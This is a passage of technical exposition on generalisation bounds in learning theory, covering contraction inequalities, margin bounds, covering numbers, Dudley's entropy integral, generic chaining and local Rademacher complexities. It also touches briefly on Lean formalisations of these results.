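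The absolute loss |f(x) − y| has G = 1, as do the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)) and the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1. The squared loss has G = 4 if predictions and labels lie in [−1, 1]. If the definition of complexity includes the absolute value, the factor in the lemma becomes 2G and the loss must be zero when the prediction is zero. Older papers often have bounds twice as large for this reason. The lemma can be loose because it uses the steepest slope of the loss, even if most predictions fall where the loss is nearly flat.

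### Several outputs

A classifier with K labels usually outputs K scores, so its loss is a function of a vector. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extends the one-example-at-a-time proof to this case. If the loss changes by at most G times the Euclidean distance between two score vectors, then

R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ √2·G·E_σ [ sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ fₖ(xᵢ) ],

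with a separate coin toss for each example and each score. The expectation on the right, without the factor √2·G, is at most the sum of the complexities of the K scores, and equals it if F lets each score vary independently of the others. Linear predictors x ↦ Wx do better if the squared entries of the whole matrix W add up to at most B². For them the expectation is at most B√(KΣᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)/n, which grows with √K instead of K. Even so, 100 labels multiply the complexity of a single output by about 14.

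Maurer shows that no inequality of this form can hold with a universal constant if it uses the simpler quantity with one sign per example, the length of the vector (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ). For example, take 10,000 inputs and 10,000 scores. Let F contain every function that gives the i-th input a score of +1 or −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let the loss be the largest score. The loss on each input can then be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so the loss class has complexity 0.5, but the vector has length 0.01 for every member of F and every choice of the signs σᵢ.

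*ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) considers losses that change by at most G times the largest change in any single score. The largest score is an example, with G = 1. Foster and Rakhlin bound the complexity of the loss class by G√K times the largest worst-case complexity of any one score, up to logarithmic factors. Maurer's inequality gives a factor of order K but uses the empirical complexity, which can be much smaller than the worst case.

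Foster and Rakhlin prove that a bound cannot have both advantages. They divide the inputs into K equal groups and let the k-th score be ±1 on the k-th group and 0 elsewhere. With K = 100 and n = 10,000, each score has an empirical complexity of at most 0.001, while the loss class has at least 0.035, or 35 times as much. The worst-case complexity of each score is at least 0.007, because all the inputs could fall into one group. In K-means clustering, which summarises data by K centres, the smaller factor improves the bound from order K/√n to order √(K/n) up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate.

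Bartlett and Mendelson apply the same idea to decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. An input reaches a leaf only if its answers match every branch on the path to that leaf. This condition is a Boolean function of the answers, and it extends to a Lipschitz function. In the resulting bound, each leaf adds either the share of training examples it classifies correctly or a term proportional to the tree's depth times the Gaussian complexity of the questions, whichever is smaller. A leaf that correctly classifies 5 of 10,000 examples therefore adds at most 0.0005, however complex the questions are.

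### Linear and kernel predictors

Consider the linear predictors f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, where ‖·‖ is now the Euclidean norm. For each outcome of the tosses, the best w has length B and points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. Therefore

R̂(F) = (B/n) E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/n) √( E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖² ) = B√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) / n.

The inequality holds because the mean of a quantity is at most the square root of the mean of its square. The last equality comes from expanding the squared norm into the terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ. When i and j differ, σᵢσⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the term averages to zero and only the terms ‖xᵢ‖² remain. Even if all the inputs are identical, the true value is about 80% of the bound.

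Now let B = 10, let every input have norm 1, and take n = 10,000. The complexity is at most 10 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.1. For a loss in [0, 1] with G = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most

2 × 0.1 + 0.041 ≈ 0.24.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of input measurements, so it is 0.24 even for a predictor with a million weights. Counting the settings of a million 32-bit weights gave a bound of 33 for the same number of examples. The improvement comes entirely from the norm limit. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 230,000 examples.

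The bound uses the norms of the inputs in the actual sample, so smaller inputs make it tighter. If 99% of the inputs have norm 0.1 and 1% have norm 1, as in the earlier example, the complexity is 0.014 and the gap is at most 0.069. The confidence term makes up more than half of that 0.069.

The bound also depends on the range of the loss. Predictions here can reach ±10, so the hinge loss can reach 11. Dividing the loss by 11 to bring it into the theorem's range, then multiplying the result by 11, makes the confidence term 11 times as large, and the bound becomes 0.65.

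The derivation also works when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures similarity and equals the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) of two feature vectors, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Kernel methods such as support vector machines use predictors of the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x). The shopper would score a new mango by adding up its similarities to the tasted ones, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight αᵢ. The squared norm of such a predictor is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). If it is at most B², the complexity is at most B√(Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ))/n by Bartlett and Mendelson's argument. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), k(x, x) is always 1, and the example above still gives 0.24.

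### Margins

Contraction does not apply to the 0–1 loss, which is not Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction changes sign. Bounding the complexity of the classifiers directly also fails in high dimensions. Linear classifiers on inputs with a million measurements have a VC dimension of a million and one, so they can produce every labelling of 10,000 suitably placed inputs, and their Rademacher complexity on those inputs is 1.

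The way out is to ask for more than the correct sign. With labels y = ±1 and a single output f(x) whose sign is the predicted label, the margin is y f(x). Fix a threshold γ > 0. The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 1 − y f(x)/γ if it lies between 0 and γ, and 0 above that. It has G = 1/γ and lies in [0, 1]. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and it is 0 for any example with a margin of at least γ. The theorem and the contraction lemma then give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

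P[ y f(x) ≤ 0 ] ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ) R̂(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For the linear predictors, the complexity term is at most 2B√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)/(γn). Only the ratio B/γ matters, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any predicted label. Bartlett and Mendelson's original version has a 4 in place of the 2 because they use the contraction lemma with the absolute value.

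A larger γ lowers the complexity term but leaves more training examples with margins below γ. The table continues the example with B = 10, using assumed shares of low-margin examples.

| γ | Training examples with margin below γ | Complexity term | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Each row holds with 95% confidence if the learner picked that γ before seeing the data. Replacing δ by δ/4 in every row lets the learner pick the best of the four afterwards and adds only 0.007. The same correction works for B when the learner computes the norm from the trained predictor instead of fixing it in advance.

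The bound stops being useful at roughly the margin where the class can fit noise. Suppose the training set has 10,000 orthogonal inputs of norm 1 with arbitrary labels. The weight vector w = 0.1 × Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ has norm 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it belongs to the class, and it classifies every example correctly with margin 0.1. At γ = 0.1 the complexity term is 2, so the bound is uninformative whatever the training result. At γ = 1, a margin that w reaches on none of these examples, the complexity term is 0.2. A predictor that fits real labels with margin 1 therefore does something the class could not do with random labels on such inputs.

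The bound holds for every f in F, however it was found, so the learner does not have to minimise the ramp loss. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general. Support vector machines instead minimise the hinge loss, which is much easier because it is convex. For γ = 1, the ramp loss is never larger than the hinge loss.

Bartlett and colleagues also bound the excess error rate in terms of the excess risk under such a substitute loss, measuring both against the best predictor of any kind. The excess error rate is at most the excess hinge risk. For the squared loss (1 − y f(x))², it is at most the square root of the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.01 still allows an excess error rate of 0.1. Since the comparison is with all predictors and not only those in F, more data does not make the bound small if every member of F has a much higher hinge risk than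 the best predictor outside F.

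## Covering numbers and Dudley's entropy integral

Massart's lemma applies to finite sets of output vectors, but a class of real-valued predictors usually produces infinitely many on a given sample. A covering argument replaces the infinite class with a finite one that approximates every member to within some distance ε, applies the lemma to the finite class, and adds a term for the approximation error. Dudley's entropy integral repeats this over a range of distances and usually gives a faster rate. Richard Dudley published it in 1967 for normal random variables, and later credited V. N. Sudakov with the first proof.

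### Covers, packings and metric entropy

A covering argument needs a distance between predictors. The L2 distance on the sample is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs:

d₂(f, g) = √( (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² )

An ε-cover of F is a set of functions such that every f in F lies within ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and ln N(ε) is the metric entropy. Measured in bits, the entropy is the length of a message that identifies a predictor to within ε, so it extends the description length ln|F| from finite classes to infinite ones. The members of a cover need not belong to F, but requiring this at most doubles the scale. Members that are not within ε of any predictor in F can be dropped, and replacing each of the others with a predictor in F within ε of it gives a 2ε-cover.

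The L∞ distance is the largest difference between the outputs of f and g, either on the sample or over every possible input. It is never smaller than the L2 distance, so its covering numbers are at least as large, and sometimes far larger. Suppose the shopper labels a mango good (+1) if its softness exceeds a threshold, and bad (−1) otherwise. On 10,000 mangoes that all differ in softness, the thresholds produce 10,001 labellings. Two thresholds with k mangoes between them have L2 distance 2√(k/n), which is at most 0.2 when k is at most 100, so 50 evenly spaced thresholds form a 0.2-cover. In L∞ distance, any two different labellings are 2 apart, so a 0.2-cover needs all 10,001. If the L∞ distance is taken over every possible softness, no finite 0.2-cover exists.

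Where an L∞ cover over all inputs does exist, it bounds the gap without any use of Rademacher complexity. Suppose the loss is G-Lipschitz and lies in [0, 1]. Replacing f by the nearest cover member changes the training risk and the population risk by at most Gε each. The learner can fix the cover before seeing any data, so the union bound applies to its N(ε) members. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

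L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2Gε + √( (ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, proves a bound of this kind and then turns to covers that need only be accurate on average over the sample. These cannot replace the L∞ cover in this argument, because two predictors that nearly agree on the sample may disagree on all other inputs. They suffice for empirical Rademacher complexity, where the inputs are fixed and only the signs are random. From here on, N(ε) uses the L2 distance on the sample unless labelled otherwise.

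Packing numbers make covering numbers easier to estimate. The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of predictors in F that are all more than ε apart. For every ε,

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The left inequality holds because one cover member cannot be within ε of two predictors that are more than 2ε apart. The right inequality holds because a largest set of predictors in F that are pairwise more than ε apart is an ε-cover. Every other predictor in F lies within ε of some member of this set, since otherwise we could add it.

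### Parameter balls, Lipschitz functions and linear predictors

Consider first the vectors of d parameters with Euclidean norm at most R. Take a largest set of them that are more than ε apart. The balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius R + ε/2. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there are at most (1 + 2R/ε)ᵈ such points. Conversely, the balls of a cover must together have at least the volume of the large ball. Hence

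(R/ε)ᵈ ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)ᵈ.

For R = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the covering number is between 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹³. Halving a small ε adds only about d ln 2 to the entropy.

A cover of the parameters gives a cover of the predictors if small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the predictions. Suppose a network has a million weights of total norm at most 10, and no prediction changes by more than the distance the weights move. At ε = 0.01, the entropy is then at most a million times ln 2001, or 7.6 million, compared with 22.2 million from counting the settings of 32-bit weights. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap falls from 33 to about 20, which is still vacuous.

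Lipschitz functions have no natural list of parameters. One example is the class of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value, which could include a smooth rule that converts softness into the probability that a mango is good. To cover this class, we can divide the horizontal axis into 20 intervals of width 0.05 and the vertical axis into 10 cells of height 0.1, and record the cell in which a function starts each interval. The function changes by at most 0.05 within an interval, so each record is either the same cell as the last or one directly above or below it. This gives at most 10 × 3¹⁹ possible sequences of records, about 12 billion. The step function through the centres of the recorded cells is always within 0.1 of the original, so the entropy in L∞ distance is at most about 23 at ε = 0.1. The same count gives 46 at ε = 0.05. The entropy is of order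 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles it. With d measurements instead of one, the number of cells to record, and therefore the entropy, grows like (1/ε)ᵈ.

For linear predictors, limits on the norm can replace the number of weights. Suppose that each of the d measurements lies in [−1, 1] and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most B. Pick measurement j with probability |wⱼ|/B and output B times that measurement, with the sign of wⱼ. With any probability left over, output zero. The expected output of this random rule is w·x. The average of k independent picks has a mean squared error of at most B²/k on the sample, so at least one outcome of the k picks is within B/√k of the predictor. Since there are at most (2d + 1)ᵏ outcomes,

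ln N(ε) ≤ ⌈B²/ε²⌉ ln(2d + 1).

For B = 1, a million measurements and ε = 0.1, the sampling argument, known as Maurey's lemma, gives about 1,450, whereas the volume argument gives about 3 million. *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (Zhang, 2002) compares Maurey's lemma with a method from online learning theory. For weights with Euclidean norm at most B and inputs with norm at most 1, Sudakov's bound, described below, implies that the entropy is at most a constant times B²/ε² for any number of measurements.

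### Covering at one scale

Suppose all outputs lie in [−1, 1], and take a smallest ε-cover. Clip the outputs of its members to [−1, 1], which can only bring them closer to F. For any f in F with nearest cover member v,

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ v(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ)).

The last sum is at most the average of |f(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ)|, which is at most ε. The sum with v is at most its maximum over the N(ε) cover members, and their output vectors have length at most √n. Massart's lemma bounds the expected maximum, so for every ε

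R̂(F) ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N(ε) / n ).

A smaller ε reduces the approximation error but makes the cover larger, so the learner chooses the ε with the smallest sum.

The term ε is pessimistic because it allows the differences f(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ) to have the same sign as σᵢ on all n examples at once, even though the class of differences has limited richness. If this class contained only a million differences, each of size 0.1, then with 10,000 examples Massart's lemma would limit their contribution to 0.1 × 0.053 = 0.0053 instead of 0.1.

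### Chaining

Chaining applies this idea repeatedly. Let c be the largest L2 norm of any predictor on the sample, so that the zero function alone is a c-cover. Set αⱼ = c/2ʲ, let Tⱼ be a smallest αⱼ-cover with T₀ containing only the zero function, and let fⱼ be the member of Tⱼ nearest to f. Then f₀ = 0, and for any number of steps N

f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_N − f_{N−1}) + (f − f_N),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The differences fⱼ − fⱼ₋₁ are the links of the chain. Four steps lead from here to the bound.

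1. By the triangle inequality, the link fⱼ − fⱼ₋₁ has norm at most αⱼ + αⱼ₋₁ = 3αⱼ.
2. There are at most N(αⱼ) × N(αⱼ₋₁) ≤ N(αⱼ)² different links at step j. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution to the complexity by 3αⱼ √(2 ln N(αⱼ)² / n) = 6αⱼ √(ln N(αⱼ)/n). The remainder f − f_N contributes at most α_N, as in the one-scale argument.
3. Since αⱼ = 2(αⱼ − αⱼ₊₁) and N(ε) grows as ε shrinks, this contribution is at most 12/√n times the integral of √(ln N(ε)) from αⱼ₊₁ to αⱼ. The integrals for successive j join up.
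4. For a chosen cutoff α below c/2, let N be the last step with α_N > 2α. Then α_N is at most 4α, and the last integral stops at α_N/2, which is above α.

The result is the truncated form of Dudley's bound:

R̂(F) ≤ inf_α [ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε ], with the integral running from α to c/2.

The constant 12 is 3 × 2 × 2. The 3 comes from the link length 3αⱼ, one 2 comes from combining the square in the bound on the number of links with the 2 in Massart's lemma, and the other 2 comes from halving the scales. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* gives the squared link length as 3αⱼ² instead of 9αⱼ², but then uses the correct length 3αⱼ, so its constants 4 and 12 are right. It integrates up to c, while Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* integrates up to infinity. The shorter range is enough because the chain starts with α₁ = c/2.

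The constants in Dudley's bound are large. If a class consists of a million rules with outputs ±1 that lie far apart, N(ε) is a million at every scale up to 0.5. With 10,000 examples, Dudley's bound is 6√(13.8/10,000) = 0.22, while Massart's lemma gives 0.053 directly.

### Rates

The benefit of chaining depends on how fast the entropy grows at small scales. Suppose ln N(ε) = ε⁻ᵖ for ε up to 1, where p now stands for an exponent. The one-scale bound is the sum of ε and a term of order ε^(−p/2)/√n. The two terms have the same order when ε is n^(−1/(2+p)), so the bound is of that order.

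In Dudley's bound, the integrand is ε^(−p/2). For p below 2, its integral down to zero is finite, so we can set α = 0 and obtain a rate of n^(−1/2). For p = 2, the integral of 1/ε down to α is of order ln(1/α), and a cutoff of order 1/√n gives (ln n)/√n. The *Note* mistakenly has only the square root of the logarithm here. For p above 2, the integral down to zero is infinite, so Dudley's original bound, which has no cutoff, is useless. A cutoff of α = n^(−1/p) makes both terms of the bound of order n^(−1/p).

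The table compares the rates for a million examples, leaving out constants.

| p | Example of a class | One scale | Value | Dudley's bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lipschitz functions of one measurement | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| 2 | Norm-bounded linear predictors | n^(−1/4) | 0.032 | (ln n)/√n | 0.014 |
| 4 | Lipschitz functions of four measurements | n^(−1/6) | 0.1 | n^(−1/4) | 0.032 |

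For p = 1 and a million examples, chaining improves the rate by a factor of 10, but the constants cancel most of this gain. With ln N(ε) = 1/ε and c = 1, the one-scale bound is 0.024 at the best choice of ε, and Dudley's bound is 12 × 1.41/1,000 = 0.017. Below about 130,000 examples, the one-scale bound is smaller. At 10,000, it is 0.11 and Dudley's is 0.17. At a trillion examples, Dudley's bound is about 14 times smaller.

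Non-decreasing functions of one measurement have an entropy of order (ln n)/ε, since we can describe each function to within ε by recording the first example at which it exceeds each of a set of levels spaced ε apart. Kakade derives a rate of ((ln n)/n)^(1/3) from a single scale and √((ln n)/n) from chaining. With a million examples, these rates are 0.024 and 0.0037 before constants.

For classes with d parameters and N(ε) = (1/ε)ᵈ, the one-scale bound with ε = 1/√n is √(d ln n / n) + 1/√n. Chaining removes the logarithm, and Kakade's version gives 10.6√(d/n). But √(ln n) is only 3.7 at a million examples and 5.3 at a trillion, so the one-scale bound is smaller for any realistic amount of data. Chaining shows here that the logarithm comes from the one-scale argument and not from the class, but it doesn't give a smaller bound in practice.

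For large p, the Rademacher complexity itself can decrease this slowly. Place n inputs on a regular grid in the d-dimensional unit cube, so that neighbours are n^(−1/d) apart. Whatever the random signs are, a function with slope at most 1 can equal 0.5 + n^(−1/d)/2 at every input with a plus sign and 0.5 − n^(−1/d)/2 at every input with a minus sign. The complexity is therefore at least n^(−1/d)/2. With d = 10 and about a million examples (4¹⁰), this lower bound is 0.125, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

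### Sudakov's lower bound

Sudakov's bound limits the complexity from below by the entropy at a single scale. Take M predictors that are all at least ε apart on the sample, and replace the random signs by standard normal draws gᵢ. The averages (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ f(xᵢ) for these predictors are M normal variables, and the difference between any two has a standard deviation of at least ε/√n. Slepian's lemma compares them with M independent normal variables of standard deviation ε/√(2n), whose expected maximum is about ε√(ln M / n) for large M. Up to a constant factor, the Gaussian complexity of F is therefore at least

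(1/√n) sup_ε ε √(ln N(ε)).

Talagrand (1996), in *Majorizing Measures*, uses this inequality as one of two main ingredients in the theory described below.

If we plot √(ln N(ε)) against ε, Dudley's bound is proportional to the area under the curve and Sudakov's to the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it with a corner at the origin. When ln N(ε) = ε⁻ᵖ with p below 2, the two areas differ only by a constant factor. For p above 2, they again agree in order of magnitude if both stop at the cutoff n^(−1/p). At p = 2 every rectangle has area 1, while the area under the curve grows like ln(1/α). Dudley's and Sudakov's bounds then differ by a factor of order ln n, and the entropy alone does not determine the complexity any more closely. (For Rademacher complexity there is a further uncertainty, since it can be smaller than Gaussian complexity by a factor that grows with ln n.)

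Sudakov's bound can also be used to bound covering numbers. Linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs of norm at most 1 have Gaussian complexity at most B/√n, by the same calculation as for random signs. Sudakov's bound then implies that ε√(ln N(ε)) is at most a constant times B, which is the entropy bound for Euclidean norms stated earlier.

### Where the integral overshoots

Norm-bounded linear predictors are the case p = 2, and Dudley's bound has an extra logarithmic factor for them. For B = 1, inputs of norm 1 and a million examples, the direct calculation gives a complexity of at most 0.001, while inserting ln N(ε) = 1/ε² into Dudley's bound gives 0.073. The constant contributes a factor of 12 to this gap, and the logarithm contributes a factor of about 6.

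Part of this logarithm comes from the estimate 1/ε², which takes the worst sample separately at each scale. But even the exact covering numbers on one sample can give too large a bound. The output vectors of the linear predictors on a sample form an ellipsoid. In the L2 distance on the sample, the squares of its semi-axes a₁, a₂, … sum to B² times the mean squared norm of the inputs, so the direct bound is √(Σₖ aₖ²)/√n. Talagrand shows that the entropy integral of an ellipsoid is at least a constant times the sum over j of 2⁻ʲ√(nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of semi-axes between 2⁻ʲ and 2 × 2⁻ʲ.

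Suppose, for instance, there are 4ʲ semi-axes of length 2⁻ʲ for each j from 1 to 10, which requires a sample of at least 1.4 million examples. The squared lengths add up to 10, so the direct bound is 3.2/√n. The sum for the entropy integral is 10, about three times as large before constants. With J groups of axes instead of ten, the direct bound grows like √J and the integral like J. If there are 4ʲ/j² semi-axes of length 2⁻ʲ for every j ≥ 1, the squared lengths have a finite sum but the integral is infinite.

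The excess arises because Dudley's bound adds up the worst case at every scale, although no single predictor is the worst case at all of them. A predictor at the end of one of the ellipsoid's long axes has no component along the short axes, so the predictors that are hard to approximate at a coarse scale differ from those that are hard to approximate at a fine one.

Talagrand's generic chaining takes this into account. It uses finite sets of predictors T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where T₀ has one member and Tᵢ has at most 2 to the power 2ⁱ. Up to constant factors, and for the best choice of these sets, the two bounds are 1/√n times

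- Dudley: Σᵢ 2^(i/2) sup_f d₂(f, Tᵢ)
- generic chaining: sup_f Σᵢ 2^(i/2) d₂(f, Tᵢ)

where d₂(f, Tᵢ) is the distance from f to the nearest member of Tᵢ. Generic chaining adds up the distances along the chain of one predictor and only then takes the worst predictor. The lecture notes *Generic Chaining* call the resulting quantity, minimised over the choice of sets, the γ₂ functional. Talagrand proves that for normal variables it is within a constant factor of the expected supremum, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant. For ellipsoids, it is at most a constant times √(Σₖ aₖ²), the correct value.

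Generic chaining is harder to use than Dudley's integral. Talagrand notes that the theorem gives no method for evaluating γ₂ in concrete cases, and that the theory gives orders of magnitude but not sharp constants. The matching lower bound holds for Gaussian variables but not for random signs. For the class whose members each output ±1 on one input and 0 elsewhere, γ₂/√n and the Gaussian complexity both exceed the Rademacher complexity by a factor of order √(ln n).

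The entropy integral is also too large for weighted votes over M rules. The votes have the same complexity as the rules themselves, at most √(2 ln M / n). If the output vectors of the rules are orthogonal, the votes have entropy of order (ln M)/ε² over a wide range of scales, and Dudley's bound exceeds the correct value by a factor of order ln M. Bounding the complexity of the votes by that of the rules is simpler here than any form of chaining.

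### Fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension is a scale-sensitive version of VC dimension for real-valued predictors. A function class F shatters a set of points at scale α if each point can be assigned a reference level such that, however the points are split into two groups, some f in F is at least α above the levels on the first group and at least α below them on the second. The fat-shattering dimension at scale α is the size of the largest set that F shatters at that scale. The pseudodimension is defined the same way, except that f only has to be on the correct side of each level, by any amount, so it ignores scale.

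If F shatters n points at scale α, then there are fixed thresholds sᵢ such that, for every choice of signs σᵢ, some f in F has σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − sᵢ) ≥ α at every point. The terms σᵢsᵢ average to zero over random signs, so the Rademacher complexity on those points is at least α. Linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B on inputs of norm at most 1 have complexity at most B/√n, so they can shatter at most B²/α² points at scale α. With B = 10, they can shatter at most 100 points at scale 1, even if each input has a million measurements and the pseudodimension is a million.

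The fat-shattering dimension and the sample size together also bound covering numbers in the L∞ distance on the sample, so the dimension is a convenient intermediate step in longer proofs. Srebro and colleagues start with the truncated Dudley bound for a class of losses. They bound the L2 covering numbers of the losses by L∞ covering numbers of the predictors, and bound those by the fat-shattering dimension. They then bound that dimension by the worst-case Rademacher complexity of the predictors. These steps add a factor of (ln n)^1.5 to their result.

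### Machine-checked proofs

Two projects have proved forms of Dudley's bound in Lean 4. The 2026 version of *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, which first appeared in 2025, proves the truncated form. The theorem covers any non-empty class of real-valued functions on a fixed sample, provided that the class has a finite cover at every scale and every function has L2 norm at most c on the sample. For every α strictly between 0 and c/2, it bounds the complexity by 4α plus 12/√n times the integral from α to c/2, as derived above. The complexity here is defined without the absolute value, because chaining bounds the supremum of a signed sum, and separate lemmas connect it to the version with the absolute value. The library also contains the direct bounds for linear predictors, which avoid the logarithm.

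Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, prove a more general theorem without the cutoff. It applies to sub-Gaussian processes, which are families of random variables whose differences have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ times the distance between the two indices. The sums with random signs are one example, with σ = 1/√n, and the sums with normal draws are another. If the index set has diameter at most D, the expected supremum is at most 12√2 σ times the integral of √(ln N(ε)) from 0 to D. For random signs, this makes the constant about 17 instead of 12. The integral must be finite, so the theorem gives no bound when ln N(ε) grows like 1/ε² or faster as ε goes to zero. The process must also vary continuously with the index and equal zero at one point, conditions that textbooks often leave out.

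Zhang and colleagues also formalise the volume bound (1 + 2R/ε)ᵈ and the sampling bound for linear predictors. They then combine the entropy integral with concentration results for normal variables to prove error rates for least-squares regression. For example, with r independent measurements and noise variance σ², the squared prediction error on the sample is of order σ²r/n.

The two projects divided the work between people and AI differently. In the 2025 formalisation, people wrote most proofs by hand over more than two years and used language models for routine rewriting. Zhang and colleagues planned the proofs themselves and had AI agents write most of the roughly 30,000 lines of Lean in about 500 hours of supervised work. Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but it cannot check that the statement matches what its author intended. In three cases the agent kept trying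 to prove a false statement, and a person found the mistake by constructing a counterexample.

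## Smooth losses and faster rates

The contraction lemma uses only the steepest slope G of the loss, which often makes the bound looser than necessary. The squared loss, for example, is steep only where a prediction is far off, which is rare for a good predictor. Bounds that use this fact shrink almost like 1/n instead of 1/√n when some predictor in the class has a risk near zero.

### Where the Lipschitz bound falls short

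Let f̂ minimise the training risk over F, and let L* be the lowest population risk in F. Symmetrisation and contraction together give

E[L(f̂)] ≤ L* + 2G·Rₙ(F).

For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs of norm at most 1, the right-hand side is at most L* + 2GB/√n. The squared loss (f(x) − y)² has slope 2(f(x) − y), which is unbounded, so the loss is Lipschitz only if predictions and labels are bounded. With B = 10 and labels in [−1, 1], predictions can reach ±10, so G = 22. For 10,000 examples, the bound on the excess risk is 2 × 22 × 10/100 = 4.4, although always predicting zero has a risk of at most 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 19 million examples. Because G grows with B, the bound grows like B²/√n, which Srebro and colleagues call "very disappointing".

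The Lipschitz bound also never shrinks faster than 1/√n, even if F contains a perfect predictor. The class of a million lines shows how loose a 1/√n bound can be. A line that mislabels a share p of all mangoes gets all 10,000 tasted mangoes right with probability at most e^(−10,000p). For p = 0.0017 this is about 1 in 24 million, so the chance that some line at least this bad has no training errors is at most about 4%. A shopper who finds a line without training errors can therefore be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 0.17% of all mangoes, whereas the earlier union bound gives 2.9%. The improvement is possible because the training error of an accurate line varies less. On 10,000 mangoes, its standard deviation is 0.005 for a line that is wrong half the time but only 0.001 for a line that is wrong 1% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for both.

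### A small loss has a small slope

Fix a label and write φ(t) for the loss at prediction t. The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β|t − u| between any two predictions t and u. If φ is also never negative, then

|φ′(t)| ≤ √(4βφ(t)).

For the proof, take any other prediction u. By the mean value theorem, φ(u) = φ(t) + φ′(s)(u − t) for some s between t and u, and φ′(s) differs from φ′(t) by at most β|u − t|. Hence

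0 ≤ φ(u) ≤ φ(t) + φ′(t)(u − t) + β(u − t)².

Choosing u = t − φ′(t)/(2β) makes the right-hand side equal to φ(t) − φ′(t)²/(4β), and rearranging gives the inequality. Geometrically, a loss that is steep when its value is close to zero would drop below zero before it could flatten out.

This is the self-bounding property. The squared loss has β = 2, so where the loss is 0.01 the inequality limits the slope to 0.28, and the true slope is 0.2. Integrating the slope instead of using the mean value theorem replaces the 4 with 2, which makes the bound exact for the squared loss. The absolute loss |t − y| has a kink at zero, so it is not smooth, and its slope has magnitude 1 however small the loss is.

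A heuristic calculation shows what to expect. Put √(4βL(f̂)) in place of G in the Lipschitz bound, and write R for the Rademacher complexity of F. This gives L(f̂) ≤ L* + 4√(βL(f̂))·R, and solving for L(f̂) gives

L(f̂) ≤ L* + 16βR² + 4√(βL*)·R.

In the example with B = 10 and 10,000 examples, R is 0.1. If L* = 0, the bound is 0.32 instead of 4.4. This calculation is not a proof, because contraction uses the steepest slope over all predictors and examples, while the self-bounding property limits only the average slope of one good predictor. A proof must exclude predictors with large losses and account for slopes that differ between examples.

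### Localisation

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, point out that ordinary Rademacher complexity does not reflect that a learning method will probably return a predictor with a small error. The local Rademacher complexity at level r is the complexity of the losses of the predictors with L(f) ≤ r. Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on it that never decreases as r grows, while ψ(r)/√r never increases. They call such a function "sub-root" and prove that, unless ψ is zero everywhere, exactly one positive number r* satisfies ψ(r*) = r*.

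This fixed point matters because we can use one bound on the risk to derive a better one. Suppose that f̂ has no training error and we know that L(f̂) ≤ r. Then f̂ belongs to the restricted class, so its gap, and therefore its risk, is at most about ψ(r), leaving out constants and the confidence term. If ψ(r) < r, this bound is better, and we can repeat the argument with ψ(r) in place of r. For example, if n = 10,000 and ψ(r) = √(r/n), starting from r = 1 gives 0.01, which is the usual 1/√n bound, then 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.00018, approaching r* = 1/n = 0.0001. Koltchinskii and Panchenko had earlier used an iteration of this kind, with local complexities computed from the training data, for classes that contain a perfect predictor.

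The general theorem needs no iteration. In one version, for losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ 2L̂(f) + 1408r* + 63 ln(1/δ)/n.

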